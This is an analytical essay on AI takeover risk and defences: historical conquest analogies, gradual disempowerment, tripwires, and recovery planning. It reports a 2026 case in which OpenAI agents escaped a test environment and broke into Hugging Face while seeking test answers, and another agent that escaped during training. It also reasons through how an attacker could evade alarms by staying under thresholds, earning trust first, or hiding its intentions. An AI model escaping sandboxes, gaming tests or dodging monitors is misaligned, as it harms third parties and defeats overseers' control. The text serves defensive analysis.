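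The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor and no capital. They lived in scattered settlements under local leaders, who joined forces and chose commanders in wartime. The Spaniards founded towns in Mapuche territory in the 1550s. Mapuche fighters killed the governor of Chile in 1553, and when the Spaniards killed two of the best-known Mapuche commanders in 1557 and 1558, others continued the war. In 1598 the Mapuche killed another governor, and within a few years drove the Spaniards out of seven towns. Spain accepted the Biobío River as a frontier in 1641, though raids continued on both sides. Chile took the territory in campaigns that ended in 1883, more than three centuries after the Spaniards founded their first towns there.

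The fall of the Inca Empire gives reasonable but incomplete support to the idea that centralized states fall and decentralized peoples survive. The empire had appointed governors and a road system built for the ruler's armies and messengers, and whoever held the ruler could use them. But an heir whom the Spaniards had crowned rebelled in 1536, and an independent Inca state lasted in the mountains until 1572.

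The Aztec case doesn't fit this pattern well. The empire was an alliance of three cities that collected tribute from many others and usually left the local rulers in place. Because authority in Mexico was spread among many cities, it was harder to take the country by capturing one ruler, but Cortés could more easily recruit an army from that ruler's rivals. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to join him. They had a dangerous enemy next door and a chance to defeat it, and Spain later granted them privileges for their help. But their choice, together with similar choices by other cities, left the Spaniards ruling everyone.

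The Mapuche case does not isolate the effect of decentralization either. Mapuche land was far from Spain's main bases and yielded much less silver than Mexico or Peru, so Spain had less reason to pay for a conquest. The Mapuche also had time to adopt horses and change their tactics, whereas the Aztecs had only two years between Cortés's arrival and the fall of their capital. Some Mapuche groups, however, fought for the Spaniards. Dispersal most plausibly helped the Mapuche by denying the Spaniards a quick victory, which gave their other advantages time to take effect. It did not protect them later against an opponent with railways, telegraphs and repeating rifles.

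### Conquest as a model of takeover

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined. He thinks people who assume otherwise have too simple a model of military conflict. He argues that Cortés and Pizarro won with a modest lead in technology and an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, partly because they had experience of conquest and their opponents had never faced conquerors from overseas. An AI might similarly win by finding allies. The war could be between human factions, and the AI advisers to one faction could have become its real rulers by the time it won.

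The usual objection is that disease might explain the conquests in the Americas without any special cunning. Historians commonly estimate that the native population fell by as much as 90 percent after 1492. Kokotajlo answers that if a force faces an opponent ten thousand times its size, and disease removes nine-tenths of that opponent's strength, a victory is still a victory over an opponent a thousand times its size. This assumes that power falls in proportion to population. But a society that quickly loses most of its officials, farmers and commanders may be unable to organize the survivors, so its power could fall much further.

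Disease can't be the whole explanation for the conquests, because much of the decline in population came in the decades afterward, and the epidemics also struck Cortés's native allies and the Mapuche. Kokotajlo also points to Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515 without help from disease. These ports gave Portugal considerable power over Indian Ocean trade, where thousands of merchants were dispersed but their routes passed through a few narrow places. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden, and Portugal did not come to rule the large states inland. His success is better evidence that a small force can seize valuable positions than that it can dominate everyone.

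The records are also a difficulty. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' extensive letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population. Men who wanted rewards from the king had good reason to credit victories to their own cleverness and to say less about what their allies did. Kokotajlo said that reading several history books had not changed his overall opinion. His strongest point holds even if the Spaniards were less cunning than they claimed, because their native allies did most of the fighting.

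In some ways an AI looks weaker than the conquistadors. The conquistadors could eat local food and live in captured houses, whereas an AI still depends on people for electricity and new chips. Modern governments can also read about past conquests and learn how conquerors generally behave, which is useful even if they can't forecast what the next one will do. By the 1850s Japan's leaders knew how badly China had lost to Britain. They signed unequal treaties with the Western powers, and their government fell in 1868, but the country modernized its army and kept its independence.

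Other differences favor the AI. Pizarro's men fell out over the spoils and fought a civil war, and one faction murdered him in 1541. Copies of an AI might cooperate better, although nobody can be sure of that. A conqueror may also be able to take power without openly seizing it. In 1757 the English East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal after making a secret agreement with one of his commanders, who kept his troops out of the battle. Eight years later the Mughal emperor, who remained formally sovereign, granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

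### When every institution makes the same choice

Capturing many institutions is hard if they resist, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions may hand control to AI without anybody attacking them. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems need people. About 60 percent of American national output pays for labor, and governments depend on their citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers. Human police can refuse to fire on a crowd. When governments need less from their citizens, they can more easily ignore them, as can happen in countries that live on oil revenue.

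AI could weaken institutions' dependence on people everywhere. If AI systems make better and faster decisions, a company that insists on close human supervision will lose business to one that does not. A country that keeps people in charge of its army or economic planning may fall behind a rival that delegates to machines. Each decision to delegate can make sense to whoever makes it. Institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI is plotting anything and each system follows its instructions.

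This argument is a serious problem for polycentric governance. A thousand companies and two hundred governments may not be independent barriers, because if they all face the same competition, they may all fail for the same reason. Those that refuse to delegate to AI don't stop the process unless enough others also refuse. Suppose ten countries start with economies of equal size. Nine keep people in charge and grow by 2 percent a year, while the tenth hands control to AI and grows by 7 percent. After 50 years, without conquering anyone, the tenth produces 55 percent of the total output, and its people have little influence over it. The growth rates are invented, and the nine could resist with tariffs or an alliance, so the example shows only that the refusal of most countries might not be enough.

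Separate institutions normally restrain one another, as when governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues think these checks could fail because influence can work in either direction. A company can spend its AI profits on lobbying for weaker rules. Even a successful remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer depends on taxes from their work.

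People who lost control in this way might stay rich, or machines might outbid them for land and energy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through small, apparently sensible decisions, and adds that people may lose the skills they would need to regain control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of individual conversations with AI language models, distinguishes harmless deference to an AI from deference that distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to adopt values that are not their own. If teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone despite such harmful deference, these individual losses of control could add up to a loss of human control over whole economies. But harm to individual users would not by itself show that this was happening.

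### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict and assume a society could slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that might slow it. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. Depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take control may organize against it long before it could. Countries may also adopt the technology at different speeds, and trends may reverse.

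This makes a smooth, uncontested decline less likely, but opposition can still fail. Fear of AI might not slow adoption either, since fear of a rival's AI could just as easily speed it up. Some of the same social forces might even help AI, for example if people became attached to AI companions and opposed restrictions on them. Still, the objection is right that dispersed authority has a real advantage. If one country bans AI judges and another adopts them, others can watch the results before choosing. This helps only if the harm becomes visible while it is still possible to change course.

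*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the account of competition in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* but questions whether well-behaved AI would disempower people. On this view, the story is convincing only if AI systems do not do what their owners want or a small group of people takes power. Otherwise, people could own shares in the companies that replaced them and have their own AI systems invest for them, so their income would come from profits instead of wages and the profits would still belong to people.

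Proponents of the gradual scenario answer that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. People who live entirely on shares could not earn the money back if they lost them, as workers who lose their savings can. Many people also own few shares or none. The disagreement is partly about what counts as well-behaved AI. A system that faithfully serves a ministry might make the ministry more powerful and the minister less so, and the two sides disagree about whether the minister would notice and correct this.

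Both sides cite the history of the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend them, which suggests that formal authority can outlast real power. Skeptics reply that the monarchy lost power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. If people gave up power to AI only after fights like these, it would resemble an ordinary takeover more than a gradual one, and defenders would have some warning.

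Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies including laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation. They regard these as stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a rule that only a few countries adopt mainly puts those countries at a disadvantage. Defending against this danger therefore requires countries to act with restraint together, which is slow and difficult when authority is dispersed. A world government could impose the rule on everyone at once, but it would also give an attacker a single center to capture.

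Rivals might manage some restraint without one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. No country would then have to accept a disadvantage alone, and each would have a reason to watch the others. Inspection would be difficult, however. An inspector can confirm that an officer must approve every launch, but it is harder to confirm that the officer understands the AI's recommendations or would ever reject one.

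## Can tripwires catch an attack nobody foresaw?

A tripwire is a condition fixed in advance whose breach sets off an alarm or a prepared response. An inspector applies the same idea when checking that an officer still approves every missile launch. Soldiers who stretch a wire across a path don't have to know who will come along it, or when, or why, but they have to be right that an intruder will use the path, and somebody has to be awake when the wire moves.

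Defenders can sometimes stop a plan they don't understand by correcting whatever has gone wrong, but they have to notice the problem first. Some tripwires sound an alarm when behavior departs from normal. Others commit someone to act once a measurement passes a set level.

### What a tripwire assumes

A water company that knows how much water its town uses at three in the morning can detect a burst pipe from the jump in flow, wherever the pipe is. This kind of alarm doesn't need a list of possible faults, but it needs a record of normal behavior from a time when nothing was wrong. If a pipe was already leaking when the company took its measurements, the leak counts as normal. An AI's activity would also count as normal if it had started copying itself before anybody began watching.

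A slow change can also get past such an alarm. Suppose an AI increases its use of computing power by 5 percent a month, and the alarm sounds if use rises by 10 percent in a month. The alarm never sounds, although after four years the AI is using ten times as much as at the start. An alarm set at twice the original level would sound after fifteen months. But it would also sound for any business that was doing well, and the people who investigated might raise the limit.

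A threshold doesn't require a description of normal behavior. For example, a company might promise to stop training a model once the model can break into a well-defended network by itself. The company doesn't have to guess which network the model would attack, but it does assume that a dangerous model would have this skill and show it when tested. The threshold would miss a model that gained power by persuading people, or one that deliberately did badly on the test.

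Defenders can also plant decoys, such as a password that opens nothing and that no employee has reason to use. Anyone who tries it is almost certainly doing something they shouldn't, so the defenders hardly need to define normal behavior. They still have to put the decoy where an intruder will find it, and the intruder must not recognize it as a decoy.

### The checkpoint argument

In a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that any path to extinction by a rogue AI passes through stages where people could see the danger growing and step in. They distrust long forecasts because the unknowns grow exponentially as one looks further ahead, so they ask what any attack would have to involve instead of trying to predict one.

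One species drives another to extinction, they say, by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and repairs. Killing them might make sense for an AI only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centers and the supply chains that connect them. Robotics advances more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. An AI could kill large numbers of people directly if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could control. Its effect on the climate would depend on how many data centers people chose to build for it.

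This is a good argument for a defense that needs little prediction. An AI needs electricity and working machines whatever its plan is, so defenders can watch factories and power stations without guessing the plan. But the argument is about extinction, and disempowering people requires less. An AI that wanted to rule people could leave them running the power stations, and might never reach the checkpoint of a fully automated economy.

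A capable attacker could also avoid tripwires by waiting until people trust it. Suppose a takeover requires 200 suspicious actions, and defenders have an independent 1 percent chance of noticing each one. The attacker goes unnoticed with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. But if it first behaves well for several years, people might willingly give it most of the access it would otherwise have had to steal. If it then needs only 20 suspicious actions, it goes unnoticed with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, even though the tripwires are as sensitive as before.

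The legal part of the route would also look like success to observers. An AI that runs a company well might win contracts, buy data centers and automate factories without breaking any rule, and competition could push institutions to hand over control even if no AI was planning anything. Governments also benefit from the industry's growth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. A government in that position can see the growth but has a strong reason not to treat it as an alarm.

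Richards and colleagues consider the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They answer that society should train people and develop software to resist manipulation, as it already does against phishing (fake messages that criminals use to steal passwords). They add that predicting a superintelligence's tactics would not lead to concrete measures. Their answer has the advantage of needing little prediction, but phishing training mostly teaches people to spot suspicious requests, and a proposal to build a profitable power station does not look suspicious.

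Waiting is risky for the attacker too, because its developer may replace it and defenders may use the time to improve their security. A tripwire that never goes off could therefore still help by forcing an attacker to take a slower route. Nobody could measure this benefit, for the same reason that the attacks deterred by random patrols can't be counted.

Checkpoints would be more useful if somebody had to act on them. The automated economy could serve as a tripwire if people chose a measurement, such as how long a chip factory can run with no people on site, and agreed in advance who must do what when it reaches a certain level. The level would be hard to choose because there is little evidence of danger at an early checkpoint, when stopping is still easy. By the last checkpoint, the evidence may be strong, but people will depend on the machines they would have to switch off.

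### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a real attempt comes on one day in 1,000, and a tripwire catches 95 percent of attempts but also goes off on 1 percent of ordinary days. In 100,000 days there are 100 attempts, and the tripwire catches 95 of them. It also goes off on 999 of the 99,900 ordinary days, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9 percent. The tripwire is rarely wrong on any given day, but most of its alarms are false because ordinary days far outnumber days with an attempt.

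Defenders could install a second wire of the same quality and respond only when both go off on the same day. If the wires are independent, both go off on only one ordinary day in 10,000, and about 90 percent of alarms are then real. But the defenders catch only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of attempts, compared with 95 percent with one wire.

As with the hospital's generators, a shared cause would undo much of the gain. If a tenth of each wire's false alarms come from something that sets off both wires, such as a software update that makes every computer behave oddly, the share of joint alarms that are real falls from 90 percent to 46 percent. Adding a third wire that reacts to the same updates would not raise that share above about half.

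| When defenders respond | Attempts caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 99,900 ordinary days | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wire goes off | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Either of two independent wires goes off | 99.75 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both independent wires go off | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Both go off, a tenth of false alarms shared | 90 | 108 | 46% |
| Both go off, half of false alarms shared | 90 | 502 | 15% |

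If the two wires share a blind spot and miss the same 5 percent of attempts, defenders who wait for both to trip will catch 95 percent instead of 90. Defenders who respond to either wire will also catch 95 percent, so the second wire doesn't improve their chance of catching an attack.

These figures apply to attacks that come at random, but an intelligent attacker would study the wires. If defenders respond only when both go off, the attacker has to avoid only the easier one. An AI that learned to avoid one wire completely would then never face a response, whereas defenders who responded to either wire would still catch it 95 percent of the time. The attacker could also set off the wires repeatedly until the defenders stopped paying attention.

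One solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. One tripped wire could suspend a single AI system for an hour while somebody checks it, and two tripped together could shut down everything connected to that system. A company with one wire would have a false alarm about every hundred days, so the short suspensions would disrupt its work very little. But if a thousand companies each had such a wire and reported every alarm to the same government office, the office would get about ten false alarms a day.

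Even an alarm that is probably false can be worth acting on. If the response always stops a real attack, responding to every alarm from a single tripwire is worthwhile when a successful attack would do more than about twelve times as much harm as the response. An hour's suspension easily meets that condition if the danger is permanent disempowerment. Shutting down a country's hospitals and banks for a week might not, especially if people doubted that the shutdown would work.

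Defenders also don't know how often to expect a real attempt. If attempts come once in 100,000 days instead of once in 1,000, only about 0.1 percent of the single wire's alarms and 8 percent of the joint alarms are real. So the wire can go off even if nobody foresaw the attack, but people need some estimate of how common attacks are before they can judge how likely an alarm is to be real.

Decoys do better here because ordinary behavior rarely sets them off. Suppose a decoy catches only half of all attempts but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. If there is an attempt every 1,000 days, 83 percent of the decoy's alarms are real. A tripwire that misses many attacks can be more useful than a sensitive one if people believe its alarms.

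### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use tools and take many actions by itself. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out and looked for the test's solutions on other companies' computers. They were trying to pass the test, not take over the world, but no human had told them to attack Hugging Face.

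Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The others come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alarm leads responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
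| July 5 | After an internal service crashes, responders find that agents had taken control of it, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until its security team cuts off network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
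| July 19 | An alarm at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity in its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, even though it had never handled an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. It uses an AI model to separate real threats from daily noise in its security signals, and the correlation between several signals revealed the break-in. The company didn't need to know what was behind the attack to see that something was wrong, which is good evidence that an alarm can catch an unfamiliar attack. But the agents had already taken passwords and some internal data by the time Hugging Face shut them out.

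The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old arrangement was slower. Its investigators also lost time because the commercial AI models they asked to analyze the attack refused. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran a freely available model on its own computers, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

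OpenAI took much longer to recognize what its own agents had done, making the connection nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face's systems and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its data. The alarm of July 19 concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords its own investigators had found, and discovered that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

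### Did anyone act on the alarms?

OpenAI's staff had three earlier chances to stop the agents. They saw the agents' messages and unauthorized internet use in late May, and alarms went off on June 27 and July 5. Staff responded too weakly, even though the tripwires were sensitive enough. In June the responders traced the activity to the hacking test and let the test continue. Their decision is easier to understand because hacking is normal in such a test, which made it hard to tell a successful test from the start of an escape.

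The response on July 5 was stronger. OpenAI took the damaged service offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service before restarting the tests. But its staff had treated the problem as a software flaw, and the agents found another flaw a day after the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although an internal team had seen it in use in May. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

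Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their review did not cover the May and June decisions, which matter most for judging whether people acted on the warnings.

California is now also suing OpenAI over those decisions. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, the attack is a poor example of one that nobody could have foreseen, though it is much easier to foresee that agents might escape than to foresee where they will go. No court has tested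 the allegations. An OpenAI spokesman quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* said that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has investigated it extensively and openly.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted more forcefully, but in stages. On July 20 it blocked the hacking test from running. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI owned the computers and wanted to stop its own models, but it still needed nine days to find them all, even though no one has reported that the models were trying to survive the shutdown.

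OpenAI also paused one type of training for its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It restarted that run on August 28, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

### Making somebody respond

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. Its monitoring programs check an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. For the most severe alerts, the programs page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

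This rule deals with the false-alarm problem. If nine alarms in ten are false, a responder who waits for proof of danger will usually do nothing and will usually be right, and may grow more confident with each false alarm until a real one comes. Under the new rule, the responder needs proof of safety instead, so an alarm that nobody understands leads to a pause, which is how defenders would want to respond to an attack nobody foresaw.

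These monitors were not running on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during its investigation, the company also used hindsight to make a monitor better at recognizing this kind of behavior. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of attack. The agents also made little effort to avoid notice. They crashed a service they depended on. An AI planning a takeover would presumably avoid doing that, and it might also keep its intentions out of any text that people could read.

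A later incident raises doubts about how well people respond once a tripwire has detected a problem. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges in its complaint that another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but no automatic system stopped the run, which continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. In the July attack, Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of more than 300 every two hours.

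SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech article from October, reports that OpenAI then also paused all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, and will resume when stricter safeguards are ready.

An alarm is also less useful if only one company hears it. If Hugging Face had known in early July that OpenAI's agents were escaping from their test environment, it could have watched for them that weekend. OpenAI's models also got into several Australian government websites during training in June. OpenAI apologized on September 28 and admitted that it should have told the Australian authorities about its first findings sooner. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had published a policy on September 16 promising to lean toward disclosing such incidents even when their significance was uncertain. California alleges that by November the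 company had publicly reported only 27 of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. Not all of these were successful attacks, but if minor escapes are common, staff may start to see them as normal and miss a serious one.

### Thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's pauses in July and September came after its agents had escaped. AI companies also have safety policies with thresholds that should make them act earlier, once a model becomes capable enough to do serious harm.

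On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to cross one of these thresholds, the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses this policy to decide what safeguards a model needs. It began releasing Astra two days later, but because the model had crossed the threshold, it limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had already been tightening its security, partly because it expected Astra to be so capable.

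That may have been a reasonable response if the restrictions work. A threshold can serve its purpose by requiring better safeguards, and if a company had to abandon every model that crossed one, it would have a strong incentive to set the threshold too high or choose an easy test. But restrictions on customers don't limit what a model does inside the company before release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

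Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a new version of the company's policy, in force since February, dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This exception is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it removes the obligation to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. It also makes the companies' commitments less independent. If three companies with similar models all follow the same rule, none has a significant lead, so all three can keep going after their tripwires are triggered.

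A company that sets its own threshold can also move it, and usually has to decide whether to do so when it has the most to lose by stopping. An outside body that could order a pause would face less of that pressure, though it would depend on the company for much of its information. California is seeking something close to this in a lawsuit that asks a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, and to impose penalties for past violations.

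## Can response and recovery plans make up for attacks that get through?

Some attacks will succeed wherever companies set their alarm thresholds, because alarms fail and people ignore some that work. Defenders then depend on resilience, the ability to keep essential functions going under attack and restore what is lost. Resilience needs little prediction. A hospital that can run for a month without the internet can do so whether a flood, a software fault or a rogue AI cut the connection.

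*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the chance p that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe from the chance q that humanity, once in such a catastrophe, avoids extinction and the other outcomes that the paper counts as existential. The chance of a catastrophe that ends in one of those outcomes is p × (1 − q), or 2 percent if p is 10 percent and q is 80 percent. Defenders can cut this to 1 percent either by halving p or by raising q to 90 percent. But they have to raise q before the catastrophe. Rebuilding institutions cannot reverse extinction, and people can recover from disempowerment only if they still control enough to rebuild.

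### Planning without a forecast

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes a way to make decisions when nobody can agree on the odds. The method, robust decision making, starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

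Suppose a country can afford one of three plans. The first three columns of figures show its losses, in billions of dollars, in three possible futures.

| Plan | Cyberattack on the grid | Epidemic | Collapse of imports | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the grid | 10 | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Stockpile medicines | 80 | 15 | 70 | 70 |
| Keep general reserves | 30 | 40 | 30 | 25 |

General reserves are the best plan in only one of the three futures, but they never cost over $25 billion more than the best plan. The planner can choose them without estimating how likely each future is. Like the farmer who sowed mixed crops, the planner can do worse than somebody who predicts correctly. Somebody who knew that an epidemic was coming would have stockpiled medicines and lost $25 billion less.

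An adaptive plan puts off part of the decision. The planners choose what to do now, what to measure, and which measurements will make them switch to something else. London's flood defenses follow the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, an adaptive plan that tracks ten indicators, including sea level. The planners needed to know how long each set of defenses takes to build, so that they could switch early enough, but they did not have to forecast the sea level in 2100. After a review in 2023, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising some of London's river defenses from 2065 to 2050.

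This works for the Thames because the sea rises slowly compared with the speed of construction. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that American defense planning has similarly relied on weapons programs keeping pace with science, and that with AI they no longer will. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, researchers would have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s. Meanwhile, the first Columbia-class submarine takes eleven years to build. If a switch takes a decade and the danger can grow in a year, the switch has to begin long before there is much evidence of danger.

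### When the opponent can study the plan

An intelligent opponent can look for whatever the defenders left out, whereas a drought does not become more likely because a city has prepared for floods. The share of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against such an opponent. Suppose a plan succeeds in 990 of 1,000 simulated futures. It has a 1 percent chance of failing if the future is drawn at random from that list, but it will fail every time if an attacker can find the ten bad futures and bring one of them about.

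Switching points have the same weaknesses as tripwires, since an attacker can stay just below them or set them off deliberately. If hospitals move to a reserve network whenever the main one fails, an attacker who already controls the reserve network will want to crash the main one.

Planners can reduce this problem by simulating an opponent who knows the plan and picks the most damaging reply. Li and Zhu take this approach to computer security in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025), treating attacker and defender as two learners that keep adjusting to each other. They describe how the field moved from guarding the edge of a network to assuming that intruders will get in and planning to keep systems working and restore them. The timing of a response is also a strategic choice. Disconnecting an infected machine at once limits the damage but may alert the intruder, whereas watching the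 intruder for a while may reveal what it wants. A defender could also choose among several backup systems at random, as the guard did between buildings.

A simulated opponent can make only the moves that its designers thought of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience a necessary part of managing AI risk, and says the challenge is that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. This is a reason to keep some resources in reserve, such as repair crews, fuel and cash, without deciding in advance how to use them. An attacker that has read the plan can't know where these will go, because the defenders haven't decided, but it can still destroy them if it knows where they are.

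### Recovery as a race

An attack that has got through may still take time to become decisive. Suppose an AI controls 0.1 percent of some vital resource, such as the world's computing power, and its share doubles every day. Suppose also that there is a point of no return, a share beyond which people can no longer win the resource back. If the attacker starts with share s, doubles its share every T days and needs share S, it gets there after

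T × log₂(S/s) days.

With a point of no return at 50 percent, this is log₂(500), or about nine days.

| Situation | Days until the point of no return |
|---|---|
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles daily, needs 50% | 9.0 |
| Needs 75% instead | 9.6 |
| Starts at 0.05% instead | 10.0 |
| Doubles every two days instead | 17.9 |

Enabling society to survive losing three-quarters of the resource instead of half would probably be very expensive, and it would gain about 14 hours. Halving the attacker's growth rate would gain nine days. As in the pinball game, the time available depends only logarithmically on the threshold but is inversely proportional to the growth rate.

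The defenders can use the extra time only if they can take the resource back. Suppose they can recover up to 2 percent of the resource each day. If they begin when the attacker holds less than 2 percent, they recover more than it gains and soon eliminate it. If they begin any later, it gains more than they recover. They therefore have 4.3 days to start. Doubling their capacity to 4 percent a day gives them only one more day. Halving the attacker's growth rate instead, with capacity still at 2 percent a day, gives them 11.2 days in total.

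These results depend on steady exponential growth, which is unlikely to last because growth usually slows as the easy targets run out. If the ratio of the attacker's share to everyone else's doubles daily, rather than the share itself, the attacker reaches 50 percent after ten days, and raising the point of no return to 75 percent adds 38 hours instead of 14. Halving the growth rate still adds ten days. But growth could also come in a single jump, in which case slower doubling would make no difference. For example, an attacker who found a flaw in software that most computers run might pass 50 percent within an hour. An attacker might also gather its share quietly for years and pass the threshold before anyone measures it. A real takeover would also involve several resources, with no agreed point of no return for any of them.

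Within those limits, the model suggests that defenders should first try to slow the spread of an attack and start recovery sooner, and only then try to endure larger losses. Banks can delay large transfers, and cloud companies can limit how quickly a new customer rents more computers. Network operators can divide their systems into sections that they can cut off from each other. Defenders can take these measures without knowing what the attacker is planning, but all of them inconvenience ordinary customers.

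### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

It is hard to judge before a disaster whether a country is ready to recover from one. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and New Zealand came 35th with 54. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported about 820,000 deaths from COVID-19, or one for every 400 people, while New Zealand had reported about 50, or one for every 100,000.

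Two countries are weak evidence, especially when one is a remote group of islands. But *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The study estimated that the world might have had 40 percent fewer infections if trust between people had been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark, assuming that trust caused the difference.

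A later study, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. It used estimates of all deaths above the normal number and adjusted for age. Without these steps, well-prepared countries look worse, because countries with good laboratories count more of their deaths and rich countries have more old people, who were much more likely to die. But the link did not appear with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, and some of the researchers had helped to produce the index.

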